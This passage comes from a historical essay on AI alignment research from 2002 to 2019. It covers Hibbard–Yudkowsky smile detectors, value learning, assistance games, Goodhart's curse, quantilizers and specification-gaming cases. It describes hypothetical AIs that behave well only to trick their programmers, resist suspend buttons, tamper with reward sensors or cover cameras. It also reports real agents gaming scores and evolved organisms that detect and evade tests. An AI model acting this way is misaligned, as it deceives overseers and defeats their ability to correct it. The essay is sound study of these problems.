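A designer could add molecular smiley faces to the negative examples. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future will contain, and would need full moral arguments to settle them. His example was the public dispute over ending life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support and the relevant considerations never affected how anyone labelled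 the pictures.

People disagreed about Schiavo's case, so human consensus cannot settle it. The smiley faces are difficult because nobody thought to ask about them, even though everyone agrees on the answer. On 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky explained why nobody would ask in time. A young AI cannot tile the galaxy with smiley faces, so it never gets feedback that they are not smiles. By the time it can, the vast number of smiley faces outweighs people's "frantic frowns".

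This objection draws on both claims. The training data lack information about what people value, as expected from the value-capture claim. This gap becomes dangerous only because a powerful system itself creates the unlabelled cases, such as molecular smiley faces, which a weak machine might never encounter.

In his 2004 revision, Hibbard tried to fill such gaps as they appeared. One part of the machine would keep learning to identify people and tell whether they were happy, and it would be rewarded when the people it currently identified agreed with its judgements. Another part would learn how to act, and its reward would be happiness as the first part currently defined it. Hibbard preferred this to a fixed recognizer because he expected the world to keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were influencing it. On 7 June 2006, he said he now rejected hard-wired values learned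 from labelled examples, and asked Yudkowsky to criticize the newer paper. Yudkowsky offered a footnote but saw no important difference between the two designs.

He argued that if the machine could mistake molecular faces for smiles, it could also mistake molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" for human agreement. The revised design is also circular, because the recognizer decides who counts as human and therefore whose agreement counts. If it ever classified the speakers as human, their chirps would count as agreement and help keep them classified that way.

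Yudkowsky had raised another difficulty in 2002. A machine that judges future events by its current goals and can modify itself would want to remove any component that might change those goals, so it would have a reason to switch off the updating. Hibbard suspected that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner with no model of the world, but Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed it had one and that this made no difference.

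Even so, relearning from people improves on the 2001 design if machines grow more powerful slowly, because people could correct mistakes while their corrections still had some effect. In his 2003 messages, Yudkowsky was worried instead about an AI that rapidly improves itself, which might leave no time for such corrections. The disagreement was therefore partly about how fast AI would advance, which neither the tank story nor the two sets of data could settle.

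### A perfect smile detector

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds in giving an AI a concept that covers every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and excludes all others. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work as intended. Once it has advanced nanotechnology, it tears off someone's face, wires it into a permanent smile and starts making copies.

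In this robustness claim, the recognizer makes no errors about smiles, and the disaster comes from a powerful optimizer using smiles as a proxy for happiness. One commenter took the point about the AI's early good behaviour further, arguing that the few smiles a young AI could earn by pleasing people would be trivial compared with the number it could make later. Its main motive for behaving well would therefore be to trick its programmers.

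Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also commented on Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was "too shallow to reflect the underlying intent". But he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligent machine might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people.

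Yudkowsky answered that no single deep abstraction is right for a given example, since an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He added that if a superintelligence would not confuse smiles with happiness, this would count against Hibbard's proposal, because the machine would still pursue the smiles it was built to value. Legg's comment therefore weakens the argument about misunderstood concepts but not the one about the perfect detector.

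An obvious remedy is to reward happiness itself. During the 2006 discussion, someone objected that an AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that there is a form of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy, and cited psychologists' distinction between *hedonic* happiness, or pleasure, and *eudaimonic* happiness, which is closer to living well. Eudaimonic happiness is a better target than a smile, but the machine would still need some way to measure it, and could still look for unexpected ways to raise the measurement.

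### Which argument came first

This exchange does not support the idea that writers on AI risk worried first about complex values and only later about strong optimization. Yudkowsky argued in December 2002 that designers must transfer moral complexity into a machine, and by May 2003 he was describing a machine that would behave well until it had the power to make mannequins. His most careful argument about conveying concepts, the one about two sets of data, came three years after that description.

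In a 2008 post, however, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant transmitting the boundaries of categories like "good". He spent most of the post on that problem and only a few sentences on the perfect detector. He called for a way of conveying values that went beyond labelled examples and written definitions, and did not suggest limiting how hard the machine optimized.

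In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the claim that his machine would tile the galaxy with smiley faces. He conceded that optimization would cause a different failure, which he described as the true error: an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

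## 2010 to 2017: plans for machines to learn human values

After 2010, researchers who accepted that human values were too complex to write down began designing machines that would learn them instead. Armstrong (2015) explained in *Motivated Value Selection* that because coding values directly into an agent is very hard and a mistake could do great harm, others had suggested letting agents learn values as they develop, somewhat as children do. These proposals didn't dispute that values are hard to code by hand, but the stronger claim, that values are hard to convey by any means, became a research question.

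### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, still argued mainly against writing human values down. They wrote that "it is difficult to specify what we want" and illustrated the problem with a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows orders to the letter. The genie gives you fifty years to supply a set of consistent moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure.

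Muehlhauser and Helm expected a very powerful AI to behave similarly. An AI told to minimize suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground, because that would be easier than building a utopia for people whose desires conflict.

Muehlhauser and Helm traced the genie's failures to two properties. *Literalness* means that it ignores everything its instructions leave out, and *superpower* means that it finds efficient methods nobody expected. These roughly match the value-capture and robustness claims, and the genie needs both properties to do its damage. In a footnote, they also quoted a 1984 warning by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the wider the range of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. Minsky added that people's goals are themselves ambiguous,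 so he had made both points in one passage almost thirty years earlier.

### Goals the machine is unsure about

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already proposed a machine that starts out not knowing its goal. Dewey objected that reinforcement learning can only produce an agent whose goal is to get rewards, which is not a goal people share. A *value learner* would instead "learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function". It assigns probabilities to a set of candidate utility functions, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected utility across the candidates.

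Suppose a value learner assigns a 90% chance that a plan is worth 10 to people and a 10% chance that it is worth −100. The average is 9 − 10 = −1, so it doesn't carry out the plan. If it can first ask someone who knows the answer, it will go ahead only in the good case, and the average rises to 9. The machine therefore has a reason to consult people that a machine certain of its goal would lack. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group, compares a value learner to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs.

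The designers still have to tell the machine what counts as evidence about the utility function. If they count smiles as proof of approval, Hibbard's problem returns. Armstrong added that an agent may have a motive to influence what it learns, for instance by avoiding a question whose answer would make its current goals harder to reach. He described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

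The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *value-loading problem* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The problem is how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, described it as the problem of "constructing superintelligences that want outcomes that are high-value". Bostrom's version covers installing any value, however trivial, while Yudkowsky's also requires the value to be good.

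Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that an agent must be "designed to learn and act according to the preferences of its ...", and called this the value learning problem. They thought it implausible that anyone could write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. They compared values to cats, which programmers cannot define by hand but can train a system to recognize. But value learning was only one of the agenda's six topics. They saw the most questions they could work on immediately in four of the others, which concerned how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all.

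Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asked how to build a machine "to reliably learn what to value and to act as its operators intended". In one of his examples, programmers train a machine to make diamond by labelling outcomes according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a better theory of physics, its model of the world may contain protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing it recognizes as an atom. It may then find no diamond anywhere and become indifferent between almost all outcomes. The complexity of human values can't explain this failure, because making diamond is a simple goal.

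Another difficulty was choosing which questions to ask. A machine trained only on examples of happy and suffering people has no information about whether happy-looking dolls count as happy people. It could ask its operators about such gaps, but Soares imagined it spending a week on questions about wind patterns and another on hills. By the time it asked whether people need brains, the programmers would have long since lost interest.

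### King Midas

Bostrom used the term *perverse instantiation* for cases in which a superintelligence meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. If its goal is to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a similar point in 2014 with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including when he touched his food.

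Russell also explained the mechanism, in a passage that Soares quotes. If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a machine has 70 kilograms of material and wants to make as many smiling objects as possible. It could make one 70-kilogram object or 70,000 one-gram objects. The objective doesn't depend on size, but smaller objects leave more material for others, so the machine makes them as small as it can. A variable that doesn't affect how many objects the machine can make, such as their colour, might stay the same, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often".

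Like Yudkowsky in the Outcome Pump story, Soares argued that patching the objective would not help for long, because the machine would keep maximizing the same count in another way. He also gave a real example that didn't involve ethics. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, which they had used to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This is good evidence that search finds unexpected solutions, although the result was only a curiosity.

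In his paper, Soares assumed that human values are complex and fragile, and explained the resulting failures by the way a maximizer treats whatever its goal omits. In a footnote, he raised the idea of building a system that "doesn't push so hard", which he called promising but beyond the paper's scope.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* was the most developed technique for learning what someone wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms that instead infer the reward from behaviour. The researcher describes the situations a person can be in, the actions available and their likely effects, then records what the person does. The algorithm looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best possible, on the assumption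 that the person acts optimally.

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A commuter who walks through the park may like trees or dislike traffic. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every action is then as good as any other. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among reward functions, such as preferring those under which the person's choices are much better than the alternatives.

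Soares objected that existing versions defined preferences in terms of what the person observes. If an operator asks a machine to hide a friend who is in danger, the machine could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who believed the report might prefer that sequence of observations, but would be horrified to learn the truth.

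Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan changed the set-up in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They pointed out that a robot watching someone fetch a morning coffee should not start wanting coffee for itself. It should want the person to have coffee. They modelled this as a game, which researchers now call an *assistance game*, between a person and a robot:

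1. The person knows the reward function. The robot knows only how likely each candidate is.
2. On each turn, both see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. The robot sees what the person did and updates its probabilities.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which the person's reward function determines.

A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total payoff. The robot shares the payoff but doesn't know what produces it, so it has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach.

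In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, but the robot initially considers every split between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. From this the robot would learn only that the person prefers staples, so it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The total is higher because the first move shows that the person is nearly indifferent. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would give the wrong inference from this move, since it assumes that the person is acting optimally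 alone.

This design does not require anyone to write down the reward function, but the designers still have to supply candidate reward functions and a model of how people's actions depend on what they want. Those actions only work as a signal to the robot if that model is right.

### Mistakes and preferences

Two arguments showed how much depends on that model. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered what a machine can infer if it doesn't know how rational a person is. They treated behaviour as the output of a *planner* p, which turns a reward function R into actions. The machine sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both p and R.

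Someone who always chooses cake over salad may like cake and choose well, may prefer salad but always act against that preference, or may have no preferences and pick cake out of habit. More data will not show which explanation is right, because each can account for everything the person would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not solve the problem either. A program that describes a person's behaviour needs only a little extra code to add that the person is perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational or indifferent, so all three explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. The explanation we would consider true, with real preferences and particular human biases, is probably longer. A machine that adopted the anti-rational explanation would try to bring about what the person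 wanted to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. The theorem shows that somebody must supply them, but not that supplying them is hard. It applies even when a person's values are simple, such as when they care only about cake.

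Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, reached a similar conclusion in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, and asked for any reasonable account of what that person wants. A machine could easily use the record to predict the person perfectly, but its predictions would include the person's errors. A machine with a complete record of an amateur's chess moves, for example, could learn to play exactly as well as the amateur. To play better, it would have to know which moves were mistakes, and human mistakes are too systematic to treat as random noise.

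Both arguments apply most directly to learning everything a person values. Researchers later called this ambitious value learning, to distinguish it from narrower learning for particular tasks.

### At the edge of the solution space

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky wrote a series of articles for Arbital, a reference site, about what happens when a powerful system maximizes an imperfectly learned goal. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that for most goals people might formalize or teach, the highest-scoring outcome is a strange extreme. He distinguished this from ordinary ambiguity. If "smile" were merely ambiguous, a machine might pick a random kind of smile, which would surprise us only sometimes. But a maximizer consistently picks an extreme, so we should expect its choice to surprise us.

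He used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a machine that has to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Forbidding it to move more than 50 kilograms does not help if it can build other machines to carry the water. Scoring it 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise does not help either, because it can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by fetching more. Telling it to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success would still allow it to flood the room, and another part of the machine, perhaps one designed to save disk space, might lead it to choose that plan.

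Yudkowsky listed the complexity of human values as a premise of this argument. If our values were simple, programmers could specify them in full, and the most extreme outcome would be the one we wanted. In his account, strong optimization causes harm by exploiting what the specification omits, so the claim that goals must withstand optimization also depends on the claim that human values are hard to capture. He gave three main ways to avoid this harm: teach the machine everything people care about, limit how hard it optimizes, or limit its impact on the world. Only the first requires solving the whole value learning problem.

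Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the way a powerful optimizer selects for errors in its own goal. The article on LessWrong applies this to value learners by separating three things: V, what people value; T, the formal target the programmers have told the machine to learn; and U, the machine's current estimate of T. Learning brings U closer to T but does not reduce any gap between T and V.

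Suppose the programmers define T in terms of human brains. At first the machine has little information about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence and avoids anything drastic. Later it scans a brain in full detail and concludes that T is highest when people are on heroin. It is no longer uncertain about T, so it ignores the shouts. This is a serious problem for designs that rely on uncertainty to keep a machine cautious, including Dewey's value learners and the robot in an assistance game. Such designs are safe while the machine is uncertain, but they stay safe only if it is converging on the right target.

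The article leaves open exactly when the curse applies. The relationship between a proxy and the real goal isn't symmetrical, since maximizing happiness would produce more smiles than usual but maximizing smiles might produce no happiness at all. In an October 2017 comment, Mind (2017) suggested that the curse resembles the problem of adversarial examples, inputs that fool a neural network. If a network estimates how good a situation is, an AI can alter the situation until the estimate is high.

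In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit optimization. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely plans, 999 have true values spread between 0 and 1, and the top-scoring one is a catastrophe worth −10. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the catastrophe. The average true value of its choice is 0.84, compared with about 0.5 for a random plan. With q = 1%, it picks from the top ten, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%, and the average falls to −0.1.

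No kind of outcome can be more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. The designer needs to know only that dangerous plans are rare in the base distribution, not which plans are dangerous or how the utility function goes wrong. But the protection applies to each choice separately. If a machine makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. A quantilizer also helps little with a task that hardly any action in the base distribution would accomplish.

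MIRI gave such ideas more prominence around this time. In a research proposal on machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) asked what kinds of objective would give a system an incentive to avoid large impacts and side effects. They also included mild optimization, which Soares had mentioned only in a footnote the year before.

### Knowing and caring

Some critics thought such plans were unnecessary because a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine too stupid to distinguish human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too stupid to be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, replied in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He wrote that a superintelligence would probably understand our values better than we do, but would act on them only if its goals already included doing so.

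His argument depends on the order of events. Programmers have to give the machine its goals while it is still fairly unintelligent, working from their own imperfect understanding of human values. By the time the machine fully understands those values, it judges any proposal to change its goals by the goals it already has. Telling it to become friendly later does not avoid the problem, because the programmers must first tell the young machine what "friendly" means.

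Bensinger suspected that getting a young machine to grasp the real meaning of instructions might be as hard as giving it human values directly, or even harder. He therefore expected a machine to gain this understanding only once it had matured. If a machine came to understand human values while its developers could still shape its goals, part of his argument would no longer apply, but the developers would still need a way to connect that understanding to the machine's goals.

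Soares and Fallenstein made the same distinction between knowing what a designer intended and caring about it. Their example was that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraception.

### The broom and the cauldron

In May 2016, Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford University whose main example involved hardly any human values. In the talk's abstract (Yudkowsky, 2016, *The AI Alignment Problem*), he asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent "could … get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate". In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the discussion of goals begins with the enchanted broom from the Disney film *Fantasia*. The broom's utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

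Yudkowsky identified two difficulties. First, the broom's utility function leaves out other things we care about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. Second, although the task sounds limited, the broom never has a reason to stop, because it can always make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. He added that the omissions matter because a more advanced system has more options, and that they might not matter much if the broom could only choose between a full cauldron and an empty one.

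He then showed how hard it is to specify restraint. A machine could be penalized for every difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the machine had done nothing, but then a machine curing cancer would have a reason to make sure that the patient still died. A suspend button is also a problem, because the machine may try to prevent people from pressing it or trick them into pressing it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had tried to balance these two incentives exactly, but the resulting machine behaved as if nobody would ever press the button.

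Yudkowsky compared alignment to building rockets because intense optimization breaks things that would survive gentler use. This is the robustness claim applied to a task that anyone can state in a sentence. But he also said nobody could write the program for a "nice AI" even with unlimited computing power, which sounds more like a claim about specification.

In a talk at Google, *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares (2017) used the same broom example and described the same two difficulties. He said that pursuing ever greater certainty makes the goal open-ended, so even small errors in the objective "will blow up". He recommended starting with limited tasks rather than trying to solve all of morality.

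Soares was more optimistic about learning the values themselves. He considered specifying them by hand even more hopeless than specifying what a cat looks like, but thought developers could plausibly build a system that learns the relevant concept of "value". He considered most of the critical work to be designing a good learning process and making sure that the machine's search for actions was properly connected to what it had learned. He thought the most important part was being able to look inside the system and check which targets it was really pursuing, since these could differ from the target it was optimized for. Natural selection, for example, optimized human beings for genetic fitness alone, but they ended up wanting love, justice and good food. Researchers later called this problem inner alignment.

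People later cited both talks in a dispute over whether MIRI had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. Soares's remark about learning the concept of "value" suggests that he, at least, did not expect this in 2017. But he also named value learning as one of the two areas where the critical work lay, so he did not consider it solved.

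## 2016 to 2019: machine learning researchers turn to rewards that agents exploit

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Some engineers had run into faulty rewards without thinking about human values at all. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it receives anything, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called *reward shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

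Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step that doesn't reach it. If each step forward earns 3 extra points, the agent gains a net 2 points for stepping forward and still loses 1 for stepping back, so it gains a point each time it goes back and forth. With unlimited time, it does better by never reaching the goal. If each step back also loses 3 extra points, the same round trip loses 2 points, and the agent heads for the goal.

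Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. When γ is 1, the additions along any route cancel until only the difference between the last potential and the first remains. Every route to the goal therefore gains the same amount, and the best route stays the best. Any other kind of addition may change the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the environment. (The online notes *Reward Shaping* trace part of this result to work by Porteus in 1975, and add that the converse rests on an assumption about which transitions are possible.)

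This remedy addresses one kind of proxy by guaranteeing that the extra rewards will not distort the engineer's original reward, however well the agent optimizes. But it takes the original reward as given, so it does not help when that reward is wrong.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper for machine learning researchers that presented wrong rewards as a cause of accidents. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected.

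"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by cause. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, had the right one but found it impractical to check often, or had the right one but trained the system on poor data. The paper's main example is a robot that cleans offices. With the wrong objective, the robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, which the paper calls a *negative side effect*. It might also switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess, which is reward hacking.

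The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to the earlier claim that a reward must capture all human values. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a designer who asks for a task usually means the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and that nobody can list in advance everything the agent should leave undisturbed. Yudkowsky had concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful, because harmful side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so developers might train a general penalty for disruption once and reuse it. They acknowledged that simply penalizing any difference from the starting state would fail, because the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things.

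"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes reward hacking in a way that is closer to the claim that rewards must withstand optimization. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may simply pour it down the drain. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks are a poor measure of which adverts are useful. A neural network that supplies the reward may give absurdly high scores to a few strange inputs. Because a reward has to be computed somewhere, a capable enough agent could tamper with the sensor or the computer. Amodei and colleagues suggested capping rewards, combining several of them, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent trying to cheat. They noted that a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing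 messes, and that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wires.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew much of this from earlier literature. It cited Bostrom and Dewey, repeated the story of the circuit that became a radio, and, like Russell, attributed side effects to an objective's indifference to whatever it omits. It left out the superintelligent agent and the need to specify everything people value. Amodei and colleagues wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They also allowed that developers of present-day systems could often correct a bad reward after seeing what it did, which Yudkowsky had ruled out for a very powerful AI.

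Calling these failures accidents has limits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the paper's problems with real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that the original categories describe poorly.

### The boat, the block and the falling creatures

In December 2016, two OpenAI researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, published what soon became the standard example of an agent exploiting its reward. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other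 boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

Anyone can state the purpose of a boat race in a sentence, so the complexity of human values cannot explain this failure. But the experiment only partly tests the robustness claim, because it compares one trained agent with people and does not show how the boat's behaviour changed as optimization increased. A weaker agent might have raced properly or drifted about.

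In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to the targets being a shaping reward of the kind Ng and colleagues had warned about. By OpenAI's account, though, the game's score measured hitting the targets, which weren't a supplement to a sound reward for racing. On that account, the developers' mistake was to adopt the score as the reward.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had been gathering such cases in a public list, which had 30 entries in April 2018 and around 60 two years later. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues argued that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error, where a poorer algorithm would not, so correct specification can matter more as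 algorithms improve. This is the robustness claim, which a list of separate cases can only illustrate.

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had similar stories, some of them decades old. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) published 32 of them, selected from 90 submissions. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Another researcher tried to evolve creatures that could jump, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some became long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air, and their scores improved almost tenfold.

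Evolved programs also exploited the tests used to score them. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by the tests they pass. When it had to fix a program that sorted numbers, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because the test did not count an empty list as out of order. In another experiment, the evolved programs had to match the contents of certain files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and every other program a perfect score.

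Patching worked in some of these cases, though sometimes only after several attempts. Sims let his creatures settle before he started measuring, so they no longer gained from falling. The GenProg researchers eventually obtained working repairs. Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms whose mutations made them reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately, but the organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. When he randomized the test, they performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, and some of them still avoided removal. He finally succeeded by tracking whole lineages. A group of physicists got a result in their first round that placed every carbon atom at the same point in space, and they gave up after the second.

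So patching often works in a simulation, where researchers can watch the result and start again. Yudkowsky's argument against patching was about a machine whose designers get no second attempt, so these experiments cannot settle it. The collections also don't show how often rewards fail, because nobody submits anecdotes about fitness functions that worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues did judge that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often because the measured goal differs from the intended one.

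### Treating a written reward as evidence

An agent could allow for situations its designers didn't foresee when it interprets their reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that the designer wrote it with particular training environments in mind. The idea is similar to assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell had worked on with three of the other researchers, except that the agent now learns what the person wants from the reward they write.

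The agent assumes that the designer was reasonably good at choosing a reward for the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is how competent the agent assumes the designer is. The agent then uses the written reward to infer the probability of each possible true reward.

In the test environment, Lavaland, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass and forgets that lava exists. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour on those maps, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer either. The robot therefore remains uncertain about the value of lava and plans for the worst case among the rewards that remain plausible.

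Suppose the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, a detour takes nine, and each step gives a reward of −1. The reward for lava might be 0, −100 or +100. The robot plans for the worst case, in which the direct route totals −105 and the detour −9, so it takes the detour. If it instead treated the three values as equally likely and maximized the average, as Dewey's value learner would, it would take the direct route, because the average reward for lava is 0 and the direct route is shorter.

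In the experiments, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor for lava and saw only raw measurements. They did worse when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it might mislabel lava as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a cautious robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. It can sometimes help the robot identify where the designer may have forgotten something, but it doesn't supply the missing value.

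Tom Everitt and his co-authors studied a different failure in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their model separates the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes, which a corruption function may have altered. Suppose cleaning a room has a true and observed reward of 0.8, while covering the camera has a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward covers the camera. This failure can occur even if the designer's intended reward is perfect, because the reward is corrupted before the agent observes it. In the boat race, by contrast, the game counted the points correctly.

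In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues made such failures easier to test with small grid environments. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the researchers want. They called a problem one of *specification* when the reward and the performance function differ, and one of *robustness* when they agree but the agent has to cope with things like unfamiliar conditions or adversaries. Despite its name, the robustness claim is about what they called specification problems.

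### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, and David Manheim distinguished four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly |
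| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | More water helps a plant to grow, until it drowns |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims games the proxy | A student copies homework to get good marks |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of MIRI's research problems. Gao and colleagues later used the example about long answers to explain how a reward model might go wrong.

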